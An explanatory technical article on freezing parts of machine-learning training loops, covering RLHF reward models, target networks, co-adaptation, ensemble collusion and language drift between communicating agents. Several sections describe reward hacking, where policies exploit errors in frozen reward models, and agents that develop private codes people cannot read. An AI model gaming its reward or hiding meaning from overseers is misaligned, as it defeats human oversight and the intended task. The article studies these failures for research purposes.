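# Freezing one part of a training loop to stop learned parts from co-adapting

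## What it means to freeze part of a training loop

In machine learning, freezing a component means holding its parameters fixed while another component keeps learning. This matters most when learned components supply each other's training signal, as with a text generator and the model that grades its text, or a network that predicts future reward and the target it learns to predict. Such components can end up satisfying the training objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Freezing one of them is a common remedy, and most pipelines for training chat assistants use some form of it.

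A neural network turns an input into an output by means of a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. To train it, an engineer picks a loss, a single number that is high when the output is bad. Calculus then supplies the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. A gradient update nudges every parameter the other way:

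θ ← θ − η·∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the parameters, L the loss, ∇L its gradient and η a small step size. A training run repeats this step many thousands of times on fresh examples. The rule doesn't depend on what the loss was meant to achieve. If L depends on two sets of parameters and both can change, the update changes both, in whatever combination reduces L fastest.

### A loop with two learned parts

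Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first ChatGPT, has two such sets. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the method into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences between answers and train a reward model on them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's ratings. The language model is the policy, the model that acts or answers. For any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over outputs. The reward model's scores for those outputs are the policy's training signal. In InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose recipe became standard, the reward model learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, and the policy then trained on 31,000.

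One turn of the loop goes like this. The policy receives a prompt x and samples an answer y. The reward model reads both and returns a score. The update then makes y more probable if the score was better than usual and less probable if it was worse. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, write the core of the update as

θ ← θ + α·A(x, y)·∇log π(y|x)

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y, α is the step size, and A, the advantage, is roughly the margin by which the answer beat expectations. The reward model enters only through A, which is a plain number. Its own parameters stay where they were.

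The standard arrangement already freezes the reward model, meaning that this learned component's parameters stay fixed while another component trains. The policy is live, meaning that its parameters are being updated. If the engineers also keep training the reward model on the policy's recent answers, both parts are live. The policy then moves towards whatever the reward model scores highly, and the reward model's training data depend on what the policy writes.

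A frozen part is still a learned approximation, with the errors it had when its training stopped. It also still processes new inputs; a frozen reward model, for example, scores each new answer. In some designs, gradients pass through a frozen network to update the one being trained, without changing the frozen network's weights.

### Degrees of freezing

The word covers several arrangements, from a part that never changes again to one that stands still for a single update.

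| Arrangement | Update rule |
|---|---|
| Never updated | frozen ← frozen, at every step |
| Stop-gradient | loss = (prediction − sg[target])², where sg[·] marks a quantity to treat as a constant |
| Periodic copy | copy ← live every N steps, otherwise no change |
| Moving average | copy ← τ·live + (1−τ)·copy, at every step |
| Fixed reference for a penalty | reference ← live once, before training; the live part then pays for moving away from it |

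*Cortex 2.0* (2026), a planning and control system for industrial deployment, permanently freezes its scoring module. Its developers first trained the module by itself on recorded runs, where operational telemetry gave the true progress, risk and stopping points. They froze it once its signals were stable. The rest of the system then trained on its scores and sent no gradient back. The module's measure of progress therefore came from telemetry alone, and later changes in the policy could not alter it.

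A stop-gradient is a much weaker form of freezing. Suppose a model outputs a prediction of 2 and a target of 5, each set by its own parameter, and the loss is their squared difference. Ordinary updates raise the prediction and lower the target at the same rate until they meet at 3.5. With a stop-gradient on the target, only the prediction moves, until it reaches 5. But the protection lasts for only one update. When the prediction and target share parameters, as they often do, the next step computes the target from the updated parameters, so the target may shift.

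Periodic copying became famous with the deep Q-network, or DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari games from screen images. Its value network estimates the total reward that will follow each action, and it learns by fitting a target that contains an estimate of later reward. Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that DQN computes the target with an older copy of the network, called the target network, and refreshes that copy at intervals. Periodic copying is also used in training language models. In the R1-Zero run described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek measured the policy's drift from a reference model, which it replaced with the latest policy every 400 steps. The run lasted 10,400 steps, so the reference model changed about 25 times.

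A moving-average copy has no such jumps. At each step, its parameters move a small fraction τ of the way toward the live ones. If the live part stood still, the gap between the two would shrink by a factor of (1−τ) per step, so with τ = 0.005 it would halve in about 138 steps. Murphy gives a typical setting equivalent to τ = 0.001, with which halving the gap would take about 693 steps. Papers differ on which term the coefficient multiplies, so 0.999 in one and 0.001 in another can describe the same copy. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, found that much larger fractions, 0.5 to 0.6, worked best for a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. A copy updated that way is hardly frozen, since it closes at least half the gap in one step.

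If the live part moves steadily in one direction, a copy with τ = 0.005 eventually trails it by a constant gap of about 199 steps' worth of movement. If the live part speeds up, the gap widens. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026), an analysis of models that learn to sample objects in proportion to a reward, shows formally that averaging alone does not guarantee that a copy used to generate samples stays close to the live part. Periodic copying has a related problem, since each refresh crosses the whole accumulated gap at once.

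These schedules overlap at the extreme values of τ. The copy never changes when τ = 0. *t-Soft Update of Target Network for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the moving average becomes a plain copy when τ = 1. This copying happens at every step, so only the stop-gradient still separates the copy from the original.

The reference policy, in the last row of the table, is a fixed copy of the policy, usually the checkpoint from which training began. Unlike the frozen copies in the other rows, it supplies no targets and scores no answers. Instead, the training objective subtracts a penalty from the reward as the live policy departs from it. The usual measure of that departure is the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is zero when they give every answer the same probability. Lambert explains that, in practice, engineers sample answers from the live policy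 and average each answer's log probability under the live policy minus its log probability under the reference. The result rises steeply when the live policy favours answers that the reference would almost never give. People call the KL divergence a distance, but the term is loose because swapping the two distributions generally changes the result.

The reference doesn't have to stay fixed. DeepSeek refreshed it periodically, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried both periodic copies and moving averages, and Zhang and Ba use a moving average that they liken to a target network. So when an engineer calls a model frozen, it helps to ask how often it changes and what the live part uses it for.

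### Four problems that freezing is meant to solve

Engineers freeze parts against four different problems, and a freeze that cures one can leave another untouched.

Co-adaptation is the problem most specific to loops with several learned parts. Two parts change to suit each other, so their joint loss falls without the intended task being done any better. The term comes from a 2012 paper on dropout by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, where it refers to units within one network that are useful only alongside certain other units. Dropout breaks up such groups by switching off each hidden unit at random half the time. In training loops, the term also covers whole models, such as a policy and its reward model, that come to fit each other during training. Co-adaptation is hard to spot from inside the loop because the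 loss looks fine. If one part is frozen, the other has to do all the adapting, and what it adapts to stays fixed.

Unstable training is a simpler failure than co-adaptation and is usually visible, since the loss may blow up. It doesn't require the parts to agree in a way that makes the results look misleadingly good. When a value network computes its own targets, each update to the estimate also moves the target, which Murphy describes as "chasing its own tail." Under some conditions, the errors compound until the estimates diverge. Computing the targets with a copy of the network that is updated slowly or periodically keeps them steady long enough for the estimate to approach them.

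A model can forget even without a second learned part, because training hard on one task can make it lose abilities it had before. In an experiment that Lambert recounts, Chu and colleagues trained a model to navigate city streets using absolute directions (north, east), then tested it with relative ones (left, right). Before this training, the model chose the correct step 80.8% of the time on the relative version. Supervised training on the absolute version cut that to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning on the same task raised it to 91.8%, so the risk of forgetting depends heavily on the training method. A frozen reference policy is one guard against forgetting, because it preserves the model's earlier behavior and lets training penalize the live model for departing from it.

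Over-optimization occurs when a part still in training raises its score by exploiting errors in a fixed scorer, while true quality stalls or falls. Freezing the scorer does not prevent this and can even make it easier, since errors in a frozen reward model persist across training steps. Lambert calls over-optimization "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF because a learned reward is only ever a proxy for what people want. A penalty for diverging from a frozen reference policy can slow over-optimization by discouraging unusual answers, but it does not correct the scorer.

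In an experiment in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), freezing the reward model removed one of these problems but left another. The tasks gave a visible reward that included a bonus for cheating. A reward model that kept training on the policy's experience would have learned to reward cheating, and the policy would then have learned to cheat. The faulty signal came from the environment, but it would have reached the reward model through the policy's own behaviour. With a reward model frozen straight after pretraining, the policy matched the paper's Oracle baseline on the true objective in five of seven tasks, which somewhat surprised the researchers. But in a single training run, the policy found errors in the frozen model and drove the predicted reward far above anything achievable, while its real performance collapsed. The effect on the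 average was small and not statistically significant.

*Cooper* (2025) reports a collapse in a language model trained on mathematics against a frozen reward model. Around step 120, the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0, and accuracy on MATH500, a set of problems with checkable answers, fell from 58% to below 52%. The remedy was to update the reward model alongside the language model. Rewards then stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%, about the same as in the frozen run before its collapse, so the benefit was avoiding the collapse. But this means two parts of the loop are learning again, and whether that is safe depends on what the reward model learns from.

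## Why parts trained together can agree on the wrong thing

When two parts learn together, their shared loss often measures only how well they fit each other. Many different pairs can fit equally well, but usually only a few do what the engineers wanted. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that train together to avoid collisions. They might all learn to swerve left, or all to swerve right. Either habit works perfectly within one training run, but robots from separate runs crash half the time when they meet.

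The loss is equally low for both habits, so training doesn't favor either one. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) points out that discouraging arbitrary conventions only partly solves the problem, because removing a convention doesn't determine what the agents should coordinate on instead. The same problem occurs in quite different training loops. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes how a model that highlights words as an explanation and a model that reads them can use a full stop to mean "positive". Two encoders trained to produce matching outputs can also both return the same constant for every input.

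### Five facts and five words

A small version of the signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969 has few enough solutions to count. A speaker sees one of five kinds of weather: rain, snow, fog, wind or sun. It sends one of the five matching English words to a listener, who sees only the word and guesses the weather. Both succeed when the guess is right.

Write s(f) for the word that the speaker sends for fact f, and l(w) for the listener's guess on hearing word w. Perfect success means that

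l(s(f)) = f for all five facts.

The speaker therefore needs a different word for each fact, and the listener has to map each word back to its fact. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to pair the facts with the words, and each has exactly one matching listener. All 120 pairings score 100%, but only one uses the words with their English meanings.

If both parts start with no knowledge of the words, every code is equally likely, so the chance of reaching English is 1 in 120. Averaged over all 120 codes, only one word in five keeps its English meaning, so an English speaker listening in would do no better than by guessing. Further training won't help, because at any perfect code the loss is already at its minimum and the gradient is zero.

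Starting both parts in English helps but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the speaker mistakenly sends "fog" for snow. An update can fix the miscommunication by moving the speaker back to "snow" or by teaching the listener that "fog" means snow. In a similar game with a predefined language, *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) found that listeners reconstructed some objects correctly from incorrect messages, a sign of language drift.

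Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, trained two neural network agents to play a question-and-answer game. One agent saw an object with a colour, a style and a shape, each with four possible values, which makes 64 objects. The other agent had to ask it questions and then name two of the three attributes. With 64 symbols each, the agents earned nearly perfect rewards in training, but the answering agent mostly ignored the questions. Instead, it used a codebook that gave each object its own pair of symbols, and sometimes more than one pair. For example, (14, 31) and (40, 1) both stood for a filled red triangle. On objects held out of training, for which the agents had no agreed code, success fell to 25.6%.

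The researchers then cut the vocabulary and erased the answering agent's memory between rounds. Symbols came to stand for single attribute values, so that "1" always meant blue when the question was about colour. Limits like these can rule out a codebook, but they can't make the agents settle on English, because every reward would stay the same if both agents swapped the meanings of two symbols.

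### Freezing the listener, faults included

If a listener that already understands English is frozen, only the speaker can adapt. For each fact, exactly one word makes this listener guess correctly, so of the 5⁵ = 3,125 ways a speaker could assign words to facts, only the English one scores 100%.

With the listener frozen, the only perfect speaker was one that spoke English, because the listener had learned English from outside evidence before the freeze. Outside evidence is information that neither learned part can alter, such as human labels, checked answers or human-written text. Freezing then prevented the speaker from changing what the listener had learned. A listener frozen with a random one-to-one code would also leave a single perfect speaker, but that speaker would almost certainly not speak English. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) gives much the same reason for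 using a fixed listener to train a language model: it anchors communication to the original training data.

Freezing the listener also preserves its errors. Suppose the frozen listener treats "snow" and "fog" as the same word and guesses fog for both. Then no word makes it guess snow, so the best possible score is 80%. Ten speakers reach that score, because either word works for fog and all five words fail for snow. English is one of the ten, but training no longer favors it over the other nine.

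The problem gets worse if the speaker can make one more sound, "zib", which isn't English and never appeared in the listener's training. The listener is a network, so it guesses something for any input. Suppose it happens to guess snow for "zib". A speaker that uses "zib" for snow now scores 100%, while correct English still scores 80%. Training will favour using "zib", although a person wouldn't know what it meant.

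| Listener | Words available | Best score | Codes that reach it | English among them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Five | 100% | 120 | Yes |
| Frozen, understands English | Five | 100% | 1 | Yes |
| Frozen, confuses "snow" and "fog" | Five | 80% | 10 | Yes |
| Frozen, same fault | Five and "zib" | 100% | 2 | No |

The two codes in the last row differ only in their word for fog. A person reading the code that uses "fog" would understand four facts out of five. The other code uses "snow", which would mislead a person, but the frozen listener scores it just as highly.

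Wang, White and colleagues (2021) found something very like "zib" when they trained speakers against a frozen listener in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*. The speaker had to describe one of three pictures of coloured shapes so that the listener would pick it. With a vocabulary of 15 relevant words, speakers succeeded in 90% of new games with the listener they had trained against, and in 80% with listeners they had not trained with. With a general vocabulary of about 51,000 word pieces, they succeeded in 94% of games with the training listener but only 36% with the others, where guessing gives 33%. Just 1% of what these speakers produced came from the vocabulary of shapes and colours. The frozen listener had picked pictures with near certainty when given strings unlike anything in its training, and the speakers had learned to send those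 strings.

### Ensembles that only look diverse

Language isn't needed for this kind of failure. In an ensemble, several networks answer the same question and the system averages their answers. Engineers usually train the members separately, which is a little odd, since only the average matters in use. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, compared two objectives for M members with predictions f₁ to f_M and a target y:

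independent: (1/M) · Σ L(fⱼ, y)

joint: L((1/M) · Σ fⱼ, y)

Independent training computes a loss for each ensemble member and averages the losses, while joint training averages the members' predictions and computes one loss on that average. One would expect joint training to produce the better ensemble, because its objective is the quantity on which the ensemble will be tested.

With squared error, a simple identity connects the two:

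joint loss = average individual loss − diversity

Diversity here is the average squared distance between the members' predictions and their mean. Take a target of 10 and two members that predict 9 and 11. Their mean is 10, so the joint loss is 0, while the individual loss and the diversity are both 1. If the members predict −90 and 110 instead, the mean and the joint loss stay the same, but the individual loss and the diversity both rise to 10,000. Any offsets that cancel leave the joint loss unchanged, so there is a continuum of solutions, compared with 120 separate ones in the word game.

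Jeffares and colleagues call the result learner collusion. The members shift their predictions in opposite directions, so they look diverse while amounting to little more than one predictor. Ordinary gradient updates are enough to produce this behavior. To test for it, the researchers trained ensembles of small networks on four tabular datasets, moving step by step from the independent objective to the joint one. Close to fully joint training, diversity rose sharply, often to well above the ensemble's squared error. Removing each member's constant offset relative to the ensemble mean typically eliminated about half of this diversity without changing the ensemble's predictions. When the researchers dropped 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at random, jointly trained ensembles got much worse because the remaining errors no longer cancelled, while independently trained ones barely changed.

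On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, joint training gave lower accuracy than independent training for all eight network designs the researchers tried, by between 4.2 and 13.6 percentage points. Five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.10% when trained independently and 62.74% when trained jointly. For five SqueezeNets, the figures were 56.25% and 42.69%. On the smaller CIFAR image sets, joint training also left a wider gap between training loss and test loss, which the researchers interpreted as overfitting. Collusion isn't always harmful, though. On one of the tabular datasets, diversity increased enormously but test error hardly changed.

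Jeffares and colleagues tried to fix this by dropping random members during training, so that no member could rely on another to cancel its error. Diversity fell, but each member saw less data and became weaker, which wiped out the gain.

### Does the joint loss cause the failure?

Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*, dispute the collusion account. They observe that cancelling offsets don't lower the joint loss, because any rise in diversity comes with an equal rise in individual loss. The arithmetic above supports this, since both terms went to 10,000 while the joint loss stayed at 0. Collusion therefore neither raises nor lowers the joint loss, and something more is needed to explain why training leads to it.

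Lin, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures*, offer a candidate. They jointly trained eight adapters, small sets of added weights, on top of one frozen language model, to answer multiple-choice questions. The ensemble's prediction was the average of the eight probability distributions. With this kind of averaging, the joint loss scales each member's update on an example by its "responsibility":

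rⱼ = pⱼ(correct answer) / Σ pₖ(correct answer)

If one ensemble member gives the correct answer a probability of 0.999 and another gives it 0.001, the second member's update has a weight of only 0.001. The member that most needs correcting gets almost no correction because the other member is already right. Members can then get stuck on fixed answers. In one ensemble built on Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model, three of the eight members gave the same answer letter to every question in one benchmark. Every member had a worse log loss than uniform guessing, but the average of their predictions performed well.

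This is a failure of optimization rather than overfitting, because it appears on the training data. With Qwen3-4B as the frozen model, joint training reached a joint loss of 0.2610 on its own training set, while independent training, which never optimized the joint loss, reached 0.0039. Lin and colleagues reduced the joint-training figure to 0.0199 by keeping the joint loss and giving the individual loss a weight of 10%. The individual loss ensures that every member gets some correction on every example. The overfitting that Jeffares and colleagues saw on images may be a separate problem, but both accounts start from the fact that the joint loss determines the members' average but not how they divide it.

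The frozen language model under the adapters did not close that gap, but a more capable one reduced the need for independent training. The least capable of the four models tested needed fully independent training to get close to the best accuracy, while the two most capable needed a weight of only 1% on the individual loss. A good frozen model gives every member a reasonable initial probability on the correct answer, so fewer members lose their training signal.

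Joint training can also work well. Özdogan and colleagues used it to identify speech sounds from noisy brain recordings, averaging a network's raw scores over many recordings of the same sound before computing the loss. With 100 recordings per sound, accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 11.3% for a network trained on single recordings, with its predictions averaged only afterwards. Averaging during training was the best method in six of the seven settings they tested. They used one network for all the recordings, which probably matters. Separate networks can learn constant offsets that cancel each other, but a single network applies the same offset to every recording, so the offset stays in the average and the joint loss penalizes it. The result is evidence against joint training being bad in itself, and it fits the view that problems come from whatever the joint loss leaves undetermined.

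### Three conditions for a useful frozen part

Freezing one part of a training loop can keep the other part on its intended task only if the frozen part contains evidence from outside the loop, stays accurate on the outputs the other part learns to produce, and is hard to exploit.

The frozen part must have learned from evidence about the choice that the joint loss leaves open. A listener trained on people's English fixes which word goes with which fact. The frozen language model in the ensemble experiment had learned from a vast amount of human text, but nothing in that text determined how eight adapters should divide the work.

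A frozen part that is accurate on familiar data can still misjudge the live part's output, because training changes that output. Each listener in Wang and colleagues' ensembles scored at least 92% on descriptions like those in its training, but that score didn't show how it would handle nonsense. The frozen part can also become less accurate without being exploited. The live part may get better at its task and start producing work of a kind the frozen part never saw, and the frozen part's judgments are then little more than noise.

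How easily a frozen part can be exploited depends on how easily training can find the errors that raise the score. A listener that misreads one message in a million is accurate by any ordinary test, but a speaker that discovers that message can send it every time. One defence is to use several frozen parts whose errors differ. When Wang and colleagues replaced the single listener with the average of 30 listeners, trained on different data and from different starting points, the share of relevant vocabulary in the speakers' messages rose from 1% to 48%, and the speakers did much better with unfamiliar listeners. Thirty randomly perturbed versions of one listener did not help, presumably because they shared most of their errors.

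Engineers can check what a part learned from before they freeze it. But its later accuracy and resistance to exploitation depend on how the part still in training changes, so a good result when it is frozen is weak evidence that it will be accurate or hard to exploit several thousand updates later.

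## Dialogue agents trained against a fixed partner

A private code is easy to spot in a game with five words for the weather, but harder to spot in ordinary English. Researchers at Facebook ran into this problem in 2017 while teaching a program to negotiate in English.

### Dividing books, hats and balls

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, asked pairs of negotiators to divide five to seven items, a mix of books, hats and balls. Each negotiator had a private list of item values, with the whole pool worth 10 points on each list. The two exchanged messages in English until one of them declared a deal, and each then separately recorded who would get what. Both scored zero if their records conflicted or if they gave up, which they could do after ten turns.

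The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a small recurrent network, a kind of language model that reads text one word at a time, to imitate them. It wrote fluent messages but compromised too readily, so they trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which two copies of the network negotiated and only one learned from its scores.

The other copy stayed frozen. Lewis and colleagues explain that updating both "led to divergence from human language", but they give no measurements of those runs. As a second precaution, they gave the learner one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates. So the experiment can't show how much each precaution helped preserve the learner's English.

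Some versions of the program also planned ahead. Before each message, they drafted ten candidates, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the candidate with the highest expected score.

| Negotiator | Score against frozen model | Deals reached with it | Score against people | Deals reached with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
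| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Imitation and planning | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning and planning | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning by itself raised the score by 1.7 points against the frozen model but lowered it by 0.4 against people. The learner closed fewer deals with people than the imitator did, though it earned slightly more in the deals it closed (6.4 points versus 6.2).

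The reason was that the learner, especially when it also planned ahead, tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. The frozen partner usually gave in, but people often ended the negotiation with nothing, although even a poor deal would have given them more. The learner also often opened a message with "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suspect that this habit came from the human dialogues, where agreement usually ended the conversation, so a simulated partner was likely to accept whatever followed "Deal".

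Nearly all the new sentences that the researchers checked were fluent English, and freezing the partner probably helped. But it also gave the learner an opponent with fixed weaknesses, which the learner found.

### Three kinds of language drift

"Divergence from human language" covers several faults. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) separated three of them, using a game in which a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener has to pick the scene described.

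Structural drift is a loss of grammar and fluency. One speaker wrote good English captions at first, but after training on the game's reward alone, it wrote "it is camping" followed by "camping" repeated several times. The researchers measured this drift by the probability a separate language model assigned to each message.

Semantic drift is a change in what words stand for, as when a speaker used "tree" to mean the ground. Such a sentence can be grammatical, so a language model that scores only the text may not detect the error. The researchers instead used a captioning model, which scores the words together with the picture.

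Pragmatic drift is harder to catch because the grammar and literal meaning can both be intact. It occurs when the speaker relies on an interpretation that a person wouldn't share. The researchers estimated it by subtracting people's success at the game from the trained listener's.

To test whether pragmatic drift could occur alone, the researchers let the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. The listener learned alongside the speaker, and more of the two networks was unfrozen in stages. When only the speaker's caption-choosing component and the listener's language component were trainable, the listener succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. When the speaker's vision network was also trainable, the figures were 92% and 90%. With both vision networks trainable, they were 96% and 88%. People's success rate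 fell only slightly, but the listener's rose relative to theirs at each stage.

In one game, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures. A person could only guess which picture was meant, but the trained listener chose correctly. The speaker and listener had apparently given the caption an extra meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was darker.

Training could produce such a convention by reinforcing a chance pattern. Suppose the speaker happens to use this caption slightly more often when the target is the darker picture. The listener's next updates make it more likely to pick the darker picture when it reads the caption. The caption then earns more reward for dark targets, so the speaker uses it for them even more often. A human reader took no part in those updates and has only the words to go on. Even careful reading won't reveal the convention,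 because the extra meaning lies in how the two networks respond to the caption.

A frozen listener stops this cycle because it can't learn to associate the caption with darkness. Lazaridou and colleagues also tried a frozen listener, trained on human-written captions. In two of their four speakers, the reward could change the network that wrote the captions. In the other two, a frozen captioning model proposed 20 captions and a learned component chose one.

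| Speaker | People's success after training with a live listener | People's success after training with a frozen listener | Frozen listener's own success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live caption writer, with a penalty for leaving its original text | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Live caption writer, also trained on human captions | 71% | 68% | 80% |
| Frozen caption writer, simple chooser | 81% | 86% | 93% |
| Frozen caption writer, chooser that predicts the listener's response | 86% | 87% | 88% |

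Freezing the listener made three of the speakers easier for people to understand and one slightly harder. All four speakers still did better with the frozen listener than with people, by as much as 12 percentage points, so some of what they learned was specific to that listener. The differences between rows are larger than the effect of freezing the listener. People best understood the speakers with a frozen caption writer, whichever listener had trained them, which suggests that freezing the caption writer mattered more than freezing the listener.

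### Seeded iterated learning

A frozen part can keep the language in place but can't improve, so one compromise is to let both parts learn for a while and then undo the language drift. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* describes a way to do this and tests it on a translation game in which a sender translates French into English and a receiver translates that English into German. Each network first learned its own language pair from translated talks. The two then trained together on picture captions, with a loss that compared only the final German with a human translation, so nothing checked the English in between.

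One round of the method goes as follows:

1. Copy the current sender and receiver. The originals are the students and the copies are the teachers.
2. Train the two teachers together on the translation task for 4,000 steps, with neither frozen.
3. Freeze the teacher sender and have it translate French captions. Train the student sender for 200 steps to imitate the resulting English.
4. Freeze the student sender, and train the student receiver for 300 steps to turn its English into good German.
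5. Discard the teachers and begin again from the updated students.

The name comes from research on how human languages evolve, in which each generation learns the language from a limited number of examples. Regular habits survive this bottleneck better than arbitrary ones. In the original theory each learner starts from nothing, but here the student carries over from the previous round, which is the "seed". When the researchers reset the student to the original pretrained model each time, the task score soon stopped rising.

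The short imitation phase acts as the bottleneck, since 200 steps are enough for the student to copy the teacher's regular habits but not all of its quirks. The evidence fits this account. After most imitation phases, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's. In a smaller game with an artificial language, the method worked best when the teachers trained for a moderate time. With too little training, the imitation kept interrupting their progress, and with too much, the student copied a language that had already drifted.

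The researchers scored both languages with BLEU, which measures the overlap of words and phrases with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. These are averages over five runs:

| Training method | German (task) | English (language) |
|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 15.7 | 29.4 |
| Sender frozen throughout | 22.0 | 29.4 |
| Both live | 27.1 | 14.5 |
| Both live, with a limit on message length | 26.9 | 23.4 |
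| Both live, with continued training on human translations | 27.4 | 29.7 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 |

When both networks were trained, the German score rose by more than 11 points while the English score halved. The receiver was producing good German from increasingly bad English, which is consistent with the two networks having developed a private code. Freezing the sender prevented this completely, but the German score was about six points lower than with seeded iterated learning. The frozen sender had learned from talks and could not adjust to captions, no matter how well the receiver learned to work around its mistakes.

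Continuing to train on human translations, a much simpler method, nearly matched seeded iterated learning, but its results depended on the weight given to the human text. At a tenth of the weight used in the table, the English score fell to 19.2, and at five times that weight the German score fell to 24.6. In a test with 22 people, both methods clearly beat unrestrained joint training, but there were too few comparisons to show which of the two was better. Neither method handled rare words well. For a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, seeded iterated learning produced "a man that the datawall of the datad".

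This method is a rather light form of periodic freezing. Two unfrozen networks train together for 4,000 of the 4,500 steps in each round. Each frozen teacher is used for only one imitation phase, and the next teacher starts from a student that has already changed. Training uses no human English after pretraining, so the language could in principle drift a little further every round. When the researchers stopped the procedure after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary joint training, the English score dropped sharply each time while the German score kept improving, so the earlier rounds had given the networks no lasting resistance to drift.

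Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, brought human text back into the loop. They had found a weakness in each of the two best methods. Continued training on human translations worked for about 150,000 steps, after which the English suddenly collapsed, and this happened reproducibly. Seeded iterated learning didn't collapse, but its sender became worse at predicting what human translators actually wrote. The combined method changes only the teachers' loss:

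teacher loss = task loss + α · loss on human translations

student loss = loss on the teacher's translations

Here α sets the weight of the human text. The combination matched the other two methods on German, avoided the late collapse and finished with the highest English score. It also predicted human translations better than plain seeded iterated learning did, though not as well as continued training on human text.

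A conflict between the task loss and the human-text loss plausibly caused the collapse. Around the time it began, the gradients of the two losses started to point in opposite directions, so a step that reduced one tended to raise the other. A larger α only delayed the collapse. Lu and colleagues suspect that the human text, which came from talks, was too unlike the captions in the task. The combined method keeps the conflict out of the student, which trains only on the teacher's translations. However, Lu and colleagues did not show that the conflict caused the collapse, only that the two coincided.

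### What a partner that can't learn costs

In a negotiation, a frozen partner limits the strategies a learner can acquire as well as the quality of its language, because some strategies pay off only if the other side can respond to them over time. *MAPoRL* (2025), which presents a method for training language models to work together, includes a toy simulation of this problem. A learner faced a partner that collaborated with a fixed probability of 50%, 60% or 70%. The learner tended to avoid collaborating, even though the partner was fairly cooperative, because nothing it did could change that probability. When both sides learned, they collaborated much more. Harmful co-adaptation and learning to cooperate both require two parts that learn, so permanently freezing one prevents both.

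A model can learn a lot from a frozen partner. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter language model to buy products from an untrained copy of the same model. Early on, the buyer learned to open with very low offers, which the seller kept refusing. Later, the buyer learned to make small concessions and argue for them. With a budget of $56 for one product, it opened at $10 and closed at $30, whereas the untrained model had paid the full $56.

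The researchers anticipated that the buyer might exploit the seller's mistakes, so they had a program check each of the seller's turns and step in if the seller agreed to a price below its own cost. This is a sensible defense, but it covers only errors that someone can write a rule for, so it misses a seller that gives in too easily to pressure.

Against the kind of seller it had trained with, the buyer earned an average reward of 0.766, where 1 means buying at the seller's cost. Against GPT-5.4, a stronger model it had not trained with, it earned 0.408. Much of that drop came from facing a tougher seller, because GPT-5.4's own reward as a buyer also fell, from 0.402 to 0.182. The trained buyer still earned more than GPT-5.4 did against either seller, so it had plainly learned something general. But its share of completed deals fell from 92% to 75%, while GPT-5.4 as a buyer stayed above 91%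 with both sellers. People had similarly walked away from the Facebook negotiator.

### Language models trained together

The experiments of 2017 and 2020 used small networks that had seen little text. Large language models start out much better at English, which may make a frozen partner less necessary. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) returned to the game of books, hats and balls with GPT-3.5 and froze neither side permanently. In each of up to ten rounds, two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers then fine-tuned the model on the dialogues with above-average scores.

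Under the original rules, the model's score with people rose from 0.8 to 4.9, and the share of its messages that contradicted the facts of the game or an earlier agreement fell from 27% to 6%. In a cooperative version, where both players earned the sum of their points, its score with people rose from 4.6 to 11.6. The gains failed to carry over to a different opponent, GPT-4, only in a strictly competitive version.

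This is good evidence that joint training doesn't always ruin a language, though the gains were limited. Under the original rules, nearly all the improvement with people came from closing more deals, and the deals got no better. Scores with people in the cooperative game had also begun to fall before the tenth round. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for serious drift, or that better language models are less prone to it. They also suggest that a model trained on text from millions of people may behave like a population of partners, which would make it harder for two particular copies to develop private conventions.

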